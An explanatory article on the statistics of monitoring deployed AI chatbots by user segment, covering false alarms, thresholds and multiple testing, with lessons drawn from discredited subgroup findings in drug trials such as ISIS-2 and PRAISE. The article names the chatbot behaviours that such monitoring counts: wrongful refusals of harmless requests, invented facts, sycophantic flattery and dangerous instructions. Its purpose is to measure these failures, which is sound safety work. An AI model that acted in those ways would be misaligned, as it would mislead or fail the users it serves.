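# Monitoring AI behavior across many user groups: telling real failures from false alarms

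## Why checking many user groups produces false alarms

Companies that run AI chatbots keep testing them after release. They sample real conversations and count how often the chatbot behaves badly. They may check for many behaviors, such as refusing harmless requests, inventing facts, flattering users into poor decisions and giving out dangerous instructions. They also break the counts down by user group, because a fault that affects only Portuguese speakers, for example, may barely change the overall average.

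When a team breaks its counts down into more groups and behaviors, more of them look bad by chance alone. Each one also contains fewer conversations, which makes it harder to tell whether a bad result reflects chance or harm.

A segment is a group of users or conversations that share a recorded feature, such as language, age band or type of task. A cell is one segment combined with one behavior, such as German speakers and wrongful refusals. A grader, which may be a person, a classifier or a second language model, labels each conversation in the cell as a failure or not, and the share labeled as failures is the cell's failure rate. A dashboard shows the cells in a grid and signals an alert by turning a cell red when its rate looks too high. An alert is a false alarm if nothing is wrong in that cell.

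### Monitoring in practice

Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, has a well-documented monitoring tool called Clio (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). A language model reads each conversation and notes attributes such as the topic or the language. The software groups conversations with similar descriptions into clusters, and a model writes a title and summary for each cluster, so analysts can study patterns without reading anyone's chats. Anthropic's safety staff used Clio to find networks of accounts producing spam, which no single conversation would have revealed. Tamkin and colleagues note that Clio cannot prove that a behavior is absent and is poorly suited to detecting rare events.

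Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, three outside research groups each used it in 2026 to study about 250,000 conversations. Its clusters are unreliable units for counting because two runs on the same data produce different ones. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) recommends classifiers with fixed categories for measuring how common something is. A grid of cells also requires such classifiers.

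Breaking results down by segment is useful because the differences can be large. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations in which people wanted advice about their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy (excessive agreement or praise) in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) graded 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions in *Who's in Charge?*. They found moderate or severe potential in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those on software development.

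Other developers count in a similar way. At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade ChatGPT replies from about 1.3 million conversations for 20 kinds of misbehavior, as reported in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. A grid of segments and behaviors is also in commercial use. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a customer-support assistant whose operators can track, by risk category and language, its failures to hand a customer over to a human.

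### One week on a dashboard

Suppose a developer tracks 25 behaviors in 40 segments, which makes 1,000 cells. In a healthy cell the behavior occurs in 0.5% of conversations, and in a typical cell the grader labels 2,000 conversations a week. (Real rates spread widely around that figure. Williams and colleagues measured fabricated facts at about 268 per 100,000 replies from one model and extremist content at 0.1 per 100,000 from another, while the sycophancy figures above run to whole percentages.)

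A healthy cell should then average 2,000 × 0.005 = 10 failures a week, but the weekly count will vary. Counts of rare, independent events have a standard deviation of roughly the square root of their average, here about 3.2, so seven failures one week and thirteen the next would not be unusual.

Statisticians begin from a null hypothesis, the assumption that nothing is wrong, which here means that the cell's true rate is still 0.5%. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a count at least as high as the one observed. Thirteen failures have a p-value of 0.21: a healthy cell does that badly or worse about one week in five. Twenty failures have a p-value of 0.0035. The developer picks a threshold in advance and raises an alert whenever the count reaches it. If the threshold is 16, the Poisson distribution, the usual approximation for counts of rare events, gives the chance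 of a false alarm:

P(16 or more failures, when 10 are expected) = 1 − Σ e⁻¹⁰ 10ᵏ / k!, summed over k = 0 to 15, ≈ 4.9%

(The exact binomial calculation gives 4.8%.)

The test must also catch real failures. Its power is the probability that it raises an alert when there is a real failure of a given size. If the true rate in a cell has doubled to 1%, the expected count is 20, and the chance of seeing 16 or more is about 84%, which is respectable power for a test of one cell.

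Now run it on all 1,000 cells. Suppose that the rate really has doubled in 20 of them and that the other 980 are healthy. On average, one week produces this:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate has doubled | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Nothing wrong | 48 | 932 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

If 20 of 1,000 groups have a real failure and the test detects 84% of them, the dashboard correctly flags about 17 groups. If the test also flags 4.9% of the 980 groups without a failure, it adds about 48 false alarms. The dashboard then shows about 65 red cells, of which about 26% mark a real failure, so a reviewer who opens four alerts can expect to find about one.

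In general, if π is the share of cells in which something is really wrong and α is the chance of a false alarm in a healthy cell:

share of alerts that are real = (π × power) / (π × power + (1 − π) × α)

With π = 0.02, power = 0.84 and α = 0.049, this comes to 0.0168 / (0.0168 + 0.0480), or 0.26. A red cell therefore has a 74% chance of being healthy. The most common misreading of a p-value is to take it for this probability, which would then be below 5%. The p-value is calculated on the assumption that the cell is healthy, so it cannot measure how likely that assumption is. The answer depends heavily on π, which nobody knows in advance. If 100 of the 1,000 cells were bad, the same test would give 84 true alerts and 44 false ones. If only two were bad, about 3% of alerts would be real.

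The same arithmetic applies to screening for rare diseases, a comparison that OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) makes for single conversations. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. For instance, if 10,000 people take a test that is right 99% of the time, about 100 healthy people and one sick person will test positive.

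The alerts also differ widely in how likely they are to be real, but the dashboard shows them all in the same red. In the running example, a cell with exactly 16 failures is truly bad only about 6% of the time. At exactly 20 failures the odds are roughly even, and at 24 the cell is truly bad about 94% of the time.

### Two ways to count false alarms

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false alarm among all the tests made. If the cells are independent, 14 healthy ones are enough to raise it to 50%, and 980 raise it to almost 100%. Williams and colleagues applied the same idea to missed misbehavior when they searched ChatGPT traffic for new kinds. They allowed a 5% chance of overlooking at least one sufficiently common kind, and divided that 5% among as many as ten possible kinds.

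The false discovery rate is the expected share of alerts that are false, about 74% here. It is often more useful for a dashboard than the family-wise rate, because a team can tolerate some false alarms each week if most of its investigations find real failures. The family-wise rate is more useful when a single false alarm would do serious harm, for example by automatically shutting down a feature.

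In practice, cells are not independent, because one conversation can belong to several segments at once, as when a German-speaking teenager asks about homework. This overlap doesn't change the average of 48 false alarms, but it makes them cluster, so some weeks have few and others have enough to look like a crisis.

### Where the errors come from

The most obvious cause of false alarms is the number of cells. With nearly a thousand cells, chance alone will give at least one healthy cell 22 or more failures, over twice its normal rate, in about half of all weeks. Anyone who sorts the grid by failure rate and investigates the top row is likely to be looking at a cell like that. Statistical corrections can make the test stricter as the number of cells grows.

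Repeating the tests produces more false alarms. A healthy cell tested on fresh data every week has a 93% chance of being flagged at least once in a year, and the whole grid produces nearly 2,500 false alarms in that time. Peeking also raises the false-alarm rate. It means testing the same data repeatedly as it accumulates and acting on the first result to cross a threshold meant for a single test.

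Small groups mostly produce the opposite error, missed failures. A healthy group with 100 conversations a week might average half a failure a week, and one whose rate has doubled would average one. To keep false alarms under 5%, the alert threshold has to be three failures, which the group with the doubled rate reaches in only about 8% of weeks. Large groups have the same problem when the behavior is rare. Williams and colleagues measured harassment at 63 per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, or about one case in a sample of 2,000.

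Measurement error causes false alarms that don't depend on chance. A grader that wrongly labels one good conversation in 200 as a failure adds half a percentage point to the apparent rate, which makes a healthy cell look like one whose rate has doubled. More data makes this false alarm more certain. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers often wrongly flagged résumé advice and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, so a segment of role-playing gamers could trigger alarms indefinitely with nothing wrong in it. Even good detectors make many mistakes. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes detectors for eight risky chatbot behaviors, such as claiming to have emotions. Averaged over the eight, 86% of the best system's detections were correct, and it caught 76% of the true cases. The test set deliberately included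 many positive cases. These are rarer in ordinary traffic, so the formula above implies that a smaller share of detections would be correct there.

There may be more than 48 false alarms a week, because that figure holds only if a healthy cell stays at 0.5% every week. In ChatGPT traffic, Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates often varied more within one model's lifetime than from one model to the next, though changes to the system's instructions along the way make the comparison less clear. When the normal rate drifts upward for harmless reasons, healthy cells cross the threshold more often than the Poisson formula predicts.

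### What a higher threshold costs

The obvious remedy is to demand more failures before raising an alert. In the running example, with the same 20 bad cells, it works like this:

| Alert at | False alerts a week (980 healthy cells) | True alerts a week (20 bad cells) | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 failures | 204 | 19 | 9% |
| 16 failures | 48 | 17 | 26% |
| 20 failures | 3 | 11 | 76% |
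| 25 failures | 0.05 | 3 | 99% |

With the threshold at 25, nearly every alert is real, and a false one appears about once in five months. But 17 of the 20 failing cells stay green in a given week, and each produces about ten extra failures a week, or 170 in total. The team sees false alarms but not these extra failures, so if it adjusts the threshold in response to complaints, it will tend to set it too high. The threshold mainly misses moderate increases in the failure rate. A cell whose rate had quadrupled would still turn red in more than 99 weeks out of 100.

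For a fixed amount of data, changing the threshold to reduce false alarms means missing more real failures, and vice versa. The right balance depends on the behavior. It makes sense to accept more false alarms when monitoring for dangerous medical advice, where a missed rise may injure people, than for wrongful refusals, where it annoys them.

More data can reduce false alerts without causing the test to miss more real failures. With 4,000 conversations in each cell and a threshold of 34, the test still catches about 17 of the 20 bad cells, and false alerts fall from 48 to about three. To get this data, the developer has to grade twice as many conversations or wait a second week while any real failure continues. A segment with only 100 conversations a week would need 40 weeks to collect 4,000.

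## What discredited subgroup findings in drug trials showed

Medical researchers faced the same problem decades before anyone monitored AI chatbots. A clinical trial usually enrolls just enough patients to show whether a treatment works on average. Doctors also want to know whether it works for both women and men, or for both mild and severe cases, so investigators break the results down into subgroups, the trial's version of segments. *Three simple rules to ensure reasonably credible subgroup analyses* (Burke, Sussman and colleagues, 2015) describes a table of about a dozen such breakdowns as a nearly universal feature of major trial reports.

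Researchers have sometimes followed up a promising subgroup result by running a second trial in those patients alone. Most findings that might be statistical flukes can't be retested this way, so medicine is a good place to learn how often subgroup findings hold up.

### Aspirin and birth signs

The ISIS-2 trial tested a month of daily aspirin in about 17,000 patients with suspected heart attacks. Of the 8,587 patients assigned to aspirin, 804 died of vascular causes within the month, compared with 1,016 of the 8,600 who got none. If aspirin did nothing, a difference that large would occur less than once in a million trials.

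*Current misconception 3* (Peto, 2011) describes how the benefit of aspirin then disappeared for some of the patients. The investigators grouped patients by astrological birth sign, calculated the effect of aspirin in each of the 12 groups, and combined the two signs where it seemed to work worst, Libra and Gemini. Among patients born under those signs, 150 died with aspirin and 147 without it. Among patients born under the other ten signs, 654 died with aspirin and 869 without it. For Capricorns, aspirin appeared to halve mortality.

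They did this to show that subgroup analysis can produce misleading results. Each sign had about 1,430 patients on average, with roughly 67 deaths expected on aspirin and 85 without it. This difference of 18 deaths has a standard deviation of about 12, so even if aspirin works equally well for everyone, any given sign will show no benefit about one time in 15. The chance that at least one of the 12 signs shows no benefit is a little over half.

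If the investigators had named Libra and Gemini before opening the data, 150 deaths against 147 would have been a real surprise. But they chose that pair from 66 possible pairs of signs after looking at the results, and testing the pair afterward can't remove the effect of that choice. A rough calculation from the death counts, comparing Libra and Gemini with the other ten signs, gives a p-value between 0.01 and 0.02, which would impress anyone who didn't know how the pair was chosen.

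A difference between the sexes is harder to dismiss than one between birth signs. The first large trial of aspirin after transient ischemic attacks (brief interruptions of the brain's blood supply) appeared to show that it prevented strokes in men but not in women. As a result, many physicians withheld aspirin from women for many years, according to Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020), in *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)*. Later studies did not find the difference.

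### Amlodipine in heart failure

The PRAISE trial investigators were much more careful. They gave 1,153 patients with heart failure either the blood-pressure drug amlodipine or a placebo. Before treatment, they separated the 732 patients with ischemic heart disease, in which the heart muscle gets too little blood, from the 421 whose heart failure had other causes, and randomized each group separately.

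Overall, 33.3% of the patients on amlodipine died, compared with 38.3% of those on placebo, a difference that chance could explain (P = 0.07). In the ischemic group, the hazard ratio (the death rate on the drug divided by the death rate on placebo) was 1.02, so the drug seemed to have no effect on deaths. In the nonischemic group it was 0.54, so the drug appeared to have cut the death rate nearly in half.

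This finding had almost every mark of a sound one. The investigators had specified the subgroup in advance and built it into the randomization. The outcome was death, which leaves little room for judgment. An interaction test, which checks whether the effect differs between groups, gave P = 0.004. There was also a biological explanation: nonischemic patients might suffer spasms in the small vessels of the heart, which amlodipine would block. Milton Packer, one of the investigators, later gave that explanation little weight, writing "Physicians can always think of a mechanism. Always" on a slide for *Experience With the Reliability of Subgroup Analyses in Trials of Interventions*, a talk to a committee advising the US Food and Drug Administration.

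The investigators then rightly ran PRAISE-2, with the same protocol, dose and definition of nonischemic disease. They enrolled 1,654 nonischemic patients and followed them for a median of 33 months. *Effect of amlodipine on the survival of patients* (2013) reports 278 deaths on amlodipine and 262 on placebo, for a hazard ratio of 1.09. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.92 to 1.29. Pooling the nonischemic patients from both trials gave a hazard ratio of 0.97.

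Specifying a subgroup in advance stops investigators from choosing one after seeing the results, and randomizing within it helps to balance the drug and placebo groups. These safeguards failed because neither eliminates the effect of chance on a comparison based on 119 deaths, the number in PRAISE's nonischemic group. The investigators also had smaller studies of other measurements in the same patients, but Packer points out that these couldn't serve as independent support. If chance puts hardier patients on the drug, their scans and blood tests will look better too.

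The interaction test had a p-value of 0.004, which means that chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 250 comparisons. But medical journals publish thousands of comparisons, and researchers launch a second trial only for the most striking. PRAISE-2 was therefore testing a result that had been selected because it was striking, even though nobody on the original team had searched the data for a significant result.

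Packer concludes from more than 40 years of heart-failure trials that subgroup findings almost never replicate, though this is an expert's impression rather than a count. Stroke researchers have had similar experiences. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* (Bath, Howard and Hacke, 2025) describes five treatments that failed in a first trial but seemed to help one subgroup. None of the five follow-up trials showed a benefit, though one never published its results. In one of the first trials, stroke patients who received nitroglycerin within six hours appeared to do far better. Animal experiments, a small pilot trial and a pooled analysis of earlier trials also suggested a benefit, but a follow-up trial in 1,149 patients found none. The first trial had tested 15 subgroups, which gives a 54% chance of at least one false positive. Bath and colleagues chose their five examples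 rather than searching systematically, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often subgroup findings fail.

### How often subgroup claims hold up

*Credibility of claims of subgroup effects in randomised controlled trials* (Sun, Briel and colleagues, 2012) examined a sample of 469 trials published in 2007. In 64 of them, the investigators claimed that the treatment's effect on the main outcome differed between subgroups. Reviewers checked one claim from each of these trials against ten criteria, such as whether the investigators had stated the hypothesis beforehand and whether they had tested only a few. Of the 64 claims, 54 met four criteria or fewer. Only six had a significant interaction test, and the investigators had correctly predicted which group would benefit more in only four. Claims in the most cited journals were no more credible than the rest.

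Cancer trials from 2004 to 2020 show a similar pattern. In *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials*, Sherry, Hahn and colleagues (2024) examined 379 large trials that reported subgroup results. Investigators tested 4,148 subgroup effects and corrected for the number of tests in only one trial. They made 101 claims that a treatment worked differently in different patients. Sherry and colleagues rated 94 of these claims as having low or very low credibility and none as having high credibility. Trials that missed their main goal contained about two more subgroup tests on average than successful ones, as one would expect if investigators were looking for a positive result after the main one failed. If all 4,148 had been interaction tests and no real differences existed, about 17 would still have produced a p-value as low as the 0.004 in PRAISE.

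Both surveys measure whether claims met good standards, not whether they were true. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their ten criteria lack compelling empirical support. Replication is the better test, and Wallach, Sullivan and Trepanowski looked for it in *Evaluation of Evidence of Statistical Support and Corroboration of Subgroup Claims* (2017). According to the summary in Maestro Database's *evaluation of evidence of statistical support and corroboration of sub group claims* (2017), they found 117 subgroup claims in trial abstracts, 46 of them supported by a significant interaction test. Researchers had tried to corroborate only five of those 46, and no attempt produced a significant interaction.

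Zero out of five is discouraging, but the sample is small and the repeat tests may have been weak. If all five effects were real and each got one retest with a 29% chance of detecting it (a realistic figure, for reasons given below), all five retests would still fail about 18% of the time. The 41 claims that nobody had checked may be more troubling.

### Why separate tests mislead

Many doubtful subgroup claims start with a reasonable-sounding comparison of separate P values. For example, investigators test a drug in men and get P = 0.03, test it in women and get P = 0.20, and conclude that it works only in men.

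Suppose instead that the drug works equally well in both sexes, that half of the patients are women, and that the trial as a whole has 80% power. The analysis of each sex has only about 51% power, because it uses half the data. In about half of such trials, the effect will be significant in one sex but not the other.

*Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials* (Brookes, Whitley and colleagues, 2001) studied this error by simulating trials in which the treatment effect was identical in every subgroup, then counting how often each method wrongly detected a difference. Interaction tests did so 5% of the time, as designed. The journal version, *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials* (Brookes, Whitely and colleagues, 2004), reports that when each subgroup was tested separately, between 7% and 64% of runs showed a significant effect in only one subgroup, depending on the features of the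 trial.

An interaction test avoids the problem by working with the difference itself. If b₁ and b₂ are the estimated effects in two groups and s₁ and s₂ are their standard errors (the typical size of the chance error in each), the test statistic is:

z = (b₁ − b₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)

A z value beyond about 2 in either direction corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. For PRAISE, the logarithms of the hazard ratios are −0.62 and 0.02, and the confidence intervals imply standard errors of about 0.19 and 0.12. So z = −0.64 / 0.23, or about −2.8. This gives a p-value of about 0.005, which matches the published 0.004 allowing for rounding.

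This test has low power. When a trial is split into equal halves, the effect estimated in each half has twice the variance of the overall estimate. Subtracting one half's estimate from the other's adds their variances, so the difference has four times the variance of the overall estimate and twice the standard error. A trial with 80% power to detect its main effect therefore has only 29% power to detect an interaction of the same size, as Brookes and colleagues also found by simulation. Reaching 80% power for that interaction would take four times as many patients, or about 100 times as many if the interaction were one-fifth as large as the main effect.

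A nonsignificant interaction test is therefore weak evidence that a drug works equally well in everyone, although investigators may be tempted to treat it as proof.

### From a p-value to a probability

Even a significant interaction test does not give the probability that a finding is real. Burke and colleagues obtain that probability from Bayes' rule, using the same reasoning that earlier showed how many red cells mark real failures. Here it is in terms of odds:

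odds after the test = (power / false-positive rate) × odds before the test

They suggest 5% as a generous prior probability that a typical published subgroup hypothesis is true, which gives odds of 0.05 / 0.95, or 0.053. If the test has 20% power and a 5% false-positive rate, a significant result multiplies those odds by 4, to 0.21. The probability that the subgroup effect is real is then 0.21 / 1.21, or about 17%, so about five in six such findings would be false.

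Burke and colleagues worked this out for a range of cases. With one subgroup comparison per trial, the probability that a significant finding is real comes to:

| Prior probability | 20% power | 50% power | 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 35% | 46% |
| 20% | 50% | 71% | 80% |
| 50% | 80% | 91% | 94% |

Running ten comparisons instead of one lowers the 80% in the middle row to 38%. The 38% is a family-wise figure, meaning the probability that every positive result in the trial is real. Any one positive result is still 80% likely to be real if its own prior is still 20%. In practice the prior drops, because investigators who keep adding subgroups soon run out of good reasons for them. Burke and colleagues recommend no more than one or two main subgroup analyses per trial, each with a prior of at least 20% and preferably above 50%.

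The rule also helps explain the PRAISE failure. If a subgroup effect is as large as the trial's main effect, a test has a 29% chance of detecting it at the usual threshold of 0.05 and about an 8% chance at 0.005. A significant result at the stricter threshold therefore multiplies the odds that the effect is real by 16, which raises a 5% prior probability to 46%. Investigators who believed in their mechanism might have started at 20% and ended at 80%, which would have justified a second trial but not a change in prescribing.

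### Judging and reporting a subgroup claim

Most claims will never get a second trial, so doctors need some way to judge them from the first. Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020), in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses*, surveyed 150 publications on the subject, collected 36 proposed criteria and asked a panel of experts to reduce them to a short questionnaire. The result, called ICEMAN, has five core questions for a single trial:

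| Question | Most credible answer | Least credible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the investigators predict the direction of the difference? | Yes, in a protocol written beforehand | No, or the result ran the other way |
| Does earlier evidence support it? | A related trial showed the same thing | Earlier evidence points the other way |
| Does an interaction test make chance unlikely? | P of 0.005 or less | P above 0.05 |
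| Did they test only a few characteristics? | Three or fewer, or they corrected for the number | More than ten, with no correction |
| For a measurement such as age, did they avoid arbitrary cutoffs? | They used the full range of values | They picked the cutoff that gave the biggest difference |

The reader then rates the claim's credibility from very low to high. Two answers in the last column normally limit the rating to low. For claims rated low or very low, Schandelmaier and colleagues advise doctors to apply the trial's overall result to every subgroup.

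The questionnaire makes people's reasoning explicit and keeps them from accepting a subgroup claim because of a small p-value alone. But PRAISE would have earned the top mark on the third question. Schandelmaier and colleagues also acknowledge that the thresholds are arbitrary, and they doubt there will ever be enough replications to check whether claims rated "high" are true more often than claims rated "low."

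Such judgments are impossible when trial reports omit the necessary information, so reporting guidelines specify what to include. CONSORT 2025 is the current edition of a widely used standard for trial reports. Its companion guide, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, tells investigators to list the subgroups they examined, explain why, and state how many they had specified in advance. They should also give the estimated difference between subgroups with a confidence interval as well as a p-value. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the corresponding guide for trial protocols, warns against concluding that groups differ because one result is significant and the other is not, and against forming subgroups from anything measured after treatment starts.

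A trial of intensive insulin therapy illustrates that last warning. The treatment seemed to raise mortality among patients who spent less than three days in intensive care and lower it among those who stayed longer. But the therapy itself shortened stays, as Schandelmaier and colleagues explain. Patients on conventional treatment had to be healthier to leave within three days, so the two short-stay groups were not comparable.

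### Subgroup effects that were real

Some treatments do work better in some patients than in others. Carotid endarterectomy, surgery to clear a narrowed artery in the neck, gave lasting protection to patients whose artery was at least 70% blocked and little or none to the others. The investigators had named only one characteristic, the degree of blockage, and only that cutoff in their protocol.

The same trial also produced a false subgroup finding. After testing more than 20 characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, the investigators reported that the surgery helped less in patients taking low-dose aspirin. A later trial randomly assigned patients to low or high doses, and those on the low dose did better. Both hypotheses came from the same patients and the same operation, but how each one arose mattered a great deal.

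In a large trial of injured patients, tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, lowered the risk of bleeding to death by 32% when doctors gave it within an hour of injury and by 21% between one and three hours. After three hours, the risk was 44% higher with the drug. The interaction test gave P < 0.0001, and the steady trend across the three periods made a chance result less likely. An average across all patients would have hidden that the drug helps early and may harm late. Schandelmaier and colleagues still rate this finding as only moderately credible, partly because no earlier trial had shown the same pattern.

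Strictly banning unplanned analyses would mean missing some real effects. Burke and colleagues cite a trial that compared bypass surgery with less invasive ways of opening the heart's arteries. There was little reason to expect diabetics to do better with bypass, but an exploratory analysis suggested that they did, and Burke and colleagues judge that the balance of later evidence supports this finding.

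A failed follow-up trial doesn't always disprove a subgroup finding either. Surgery for bleeding in the brain, one of the five stroke treatments that Bath and colleagues discuss, seemed to help when the bleeding was close to the surface. The second trial had only 601 patients and no significant result. Pooling its data with those of similar patients in the first trial still gives an odds ratio of 0.78 in favor of surgery, with a confidence interval that just reaches 1. The results of a more recent trial of a less invasive operation also favor surgery.

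Patients can benefit by different amounts even when a drug has the same relative effect on all of them. If aspirin cuts everyone's risk of death by a fifth, a 20% risk falls by 4 percentage points and a 2% risk falls by 0.4 points. Peto therefore recommends using a trial's overall relative effect as a guide for every subgroup, then considering each patient's initial risk. This is a blunt form of shrinkage, because it gives little weight to a subgroup's own noisy result.

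Chance often makes an effective treatment look useless in a subgroup, as it did for Libras, but it rarely makes one look significantly harmful. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* cites a calculation by Li and colleagues for a treatment that works equally well in 15 subgroups and shows a significant benefit overall. The chance of a significant harmful result in any of the 15 is below 1%, so such a result deserves a closer look.

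### What carries over to monitoring

The warning about separate tests also applies to a dashboard. Suppose a model update raises the rate of wrongful refusals from 0.5% to 0.75% for everybody. Each of the 40 segments now averages 15 failures a week, just under the alert threshold of 16, so about 17 of them will turn red in a typical week. If the red segments include German, Korean and teenage users, a team that checks each segment separately might look for what those groups have in common, even though the fault affects everyone. Even in a quiet week, 16 failures in a red segment and 15 in a green one are no evidence that the two segments differ.

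Picking the worst cell from a sorted grid of 1,000 is like repeating the Libra and Gemini analysis with 1,000 star signs. A plausible explanation for the result adds little protection against a false alarm, since engineers can think of mechanisms as easily as physicians can. The insulin example also applies, because a chatbot can affect which segment a conversation falls into. If an update makes bad conversations end sooner, the failure rate among short conversations will rise even if the chatbot fails no more often than before.

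In drug trials, the advice to assume that groups are alike applies to the effect of a treatment, which is often similar across patients. It does not apply to underlying rates, which can differ enormously. Older patients, for example, die more often after a heart attack than younger ones. A monitoring dashboard shows rates, so teams should expect gaps between groups. Anthropic, for instance, found that sycophancy was far more common in conversations about spirituality than in requests for personal advice overall. It is more reasonable to start by assuming that groups are alike when measuring changes, such as the effect of an update. Even then, there is no randomization to make the segments comparable, so a difference may come from what people ask rather than from how the chatbot treats them.

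Monitoring has a statistical advantage over trials. A trial's interaction test needs four times the data because it subtracts one uncertain treatment effect from another. A monitor can compare one segment's rate with the combined rate of the other 39. If the segments are equal in size, the comparison group is so large that it adds less than 3% to the variance.

The biggest difference is that a trial produces its estimate once. Checking a doubtful result means recruiting new patients, and PRAISE-2 followed its patients for almost three years. A monitoring team can test a suspicious cell on new conversations the following week. Ruling out a false lead therefore takes much less time and effort, so the team can reasonably follow up signals that a cardiologist should ignore. It can also look for trouble where nobody predicted it, which is how doctors noticed myocarditis in young men after some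 COVID-19 vaccinations. Under Burke's limit of one or two subgroups, a safety team would leave most of its 1,000 cells unchecked.

Continuous monitoring has difficulties that a single analysis at the end of a trial does not, because false alarms build up over repeated tests and the product itself changes. Amlodipine was the same molecule in both PRAISE trials, but a developer may alter a chatbot's instructions or replace its model between tests. If a failure flagged in one cell does not replicate, it may have been a false alarm, or it may have been real and fixed by a later update.

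## Defining the comparison and measuring the behavior

Someone has to choose what a dashboard compares failure rates with. A cell may turn red because its failure rate is above a fixed limit, higher than in other groups, or higher than in an earlier period. Each comparison needs its own test and usually points to a different repair.

### Three questions about one cell

Let p be the cell's current failure rate, q the combined rate of the same behavior in the other 39 segments, and b the cell's own rate in a baseline period, such as the month before a model update. Each question has its own null hypothesis:

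| Question | Null hypothesis | Tolerance in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Is the rate above a fixed limit? | p ≤ limit | limit of 1% |
| Is it higher than in other groups? | p − q ≤ margin | 0.25 percentage points |
| Has it risen since the baseline? | p − b ≤ margin | 0.25 percentage points |

The margin is the largest difference the team is willing to ignore. Without one, even a trivial difference will trigger an alert given enough data. For example, if a cell's true rate is 0.55% and the team tests it against exactly 0.5%, a sample of a million conversations will almost certainly trigger an alert.

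Three cells with known true rates show how the answers come apart:

| Cell | Now | Baseline | Other segments now | Over the limit? | Above other groups? | Risen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German speakers, wrongful refusals | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.5% | No | Yes | No |
| Korean speakers, invented facts | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% | No | No | Yes |
| Teenagers, flattery | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% | Yes | No | No |

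The German cell has a long-standing gap, so the team should look for a cause specific to German. The Korean cell is close to average, but its failure rate has tripled, and a dashboard that only compared groups would not show that increase. The chatbot flatters everyone too much, so a fix aimed at teenagers would leave most of the problem unsolved.

With real data, the test subtracts the margin before dividing by the standard error. For the rise since the baseline:

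z = (p − b − margin) / √(p(1 − p)/n + b(1 − b)/m)

where n and m are the numbers of conversations in the current and baseline periods. Suppose the Korean cell has 12 failures in 2,000 conversations this week and had 40 in 20,000 before. With no margin, z is about 2.3, well past the 1.64 that a one-sided 5% test requires. With the margin, z is only 0.85. The data show that the rate has risen but not that it has risen by more than the team tolerates. After five weeks at the same rate, z would be 1.8.

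*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes tests of this kind for medical AI. It cites a review which found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. The "performance deviation" test checks whether a model's performance has fallen by more than a set margin from its level before deployment, and the "specification threshold" test checks whether it has fallen below a minimum standard. These correspond to the baseline and fixed-limit questions above. Neither test compares one group with another, which would be the dashboard's equivalent of a trial's interaction test.

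Dolin and colleagues recommend the deviation test for showing that performance has held up, but it can't show that in this form. Its null hypothesis is that performance has held up, so a segment with very little data will nearly always pass. A segment with no failures in 100 conversations could still have a true failure rate of 3%, six times the normal rate. To show that a segment is healthy, the team has to make the null hypothesis that its failure rate is too high, and then have enough data to reject it.

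The proposal also includes a search for the subgroup whose performance has dropped the most, among all those of at least a minimum size. Dolin and colleagues list this as an open problem. One difficulty, as with Libra and Gemini, is that the search always returns a group, even if nothing has changed. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) calculated the gap to expect between the best- and worst-served of ten languages when a classifier's true error rate is 10% in all of them. With 100 test cases per language, the average gap is 9.2 percentage points, and with 400 it is still 4.6. They recommend publishing this expected gap beside the observed one.

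Dolin and colleagues designed their framework for models that predict a diagnosis or a risk, and they say it does not yet cover language models. The hypotheses are easy to apply to language models because they concern a rate. Measuring that rate is harder, because a chatbot's users choose what to ask and a grader has to decide what counts as a failure.

### Groups that ask harder questions

Suppose that Portuguese speakers get invented facts in 20 of 2,000 conversations, or 1%, while the other 39 segments together get them in 390 of 78,000, or 0.5%. Separating routine questions from hard ones gives this:

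| | Portuguese speakers | Other segments |
|---|---|---|
| Routine questions | 2 failures in 800 (0.25%) | 156 in 62,400 (0.25%) |
| Hard questions | 18 failures in 1,200 (1.5%) | 234 in 15,600 (1.5%) |
| All questions | 20 failures in 2,000 (1.0%) | 390 in 78,000 (0.5%) |

The chatbot does equally well for both groups on questions of the same difficulty, but Portuguese speakers ask hard questions three times as often. Epidemiologists call this a difference in case mix. They commonly adjust for it by calculating how many failures the group would have if its questions at each difficulty level failed at the same rate as everyone else's. Here the expected number is 800 × 0.0025 + 1,200 × 0.015 = 20, the same as the number observed.

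A change in case mix can also look like a rise in failures over time. If exam season increased the share of hard questions from Portuguese speakers from 20% to 60%, their failure rate would double even if the chatbot hadn't changed. For this reason, Dolin and colleagues test whether the patient population has changed before they test whether the model has become worse. A fixed limit, however, should be compared with the unadjusted rate. Portuguese speakers receive invented facts in 1% of their conversations, and if that is too many, the difficulty of their questions doesn't make it acceptable.

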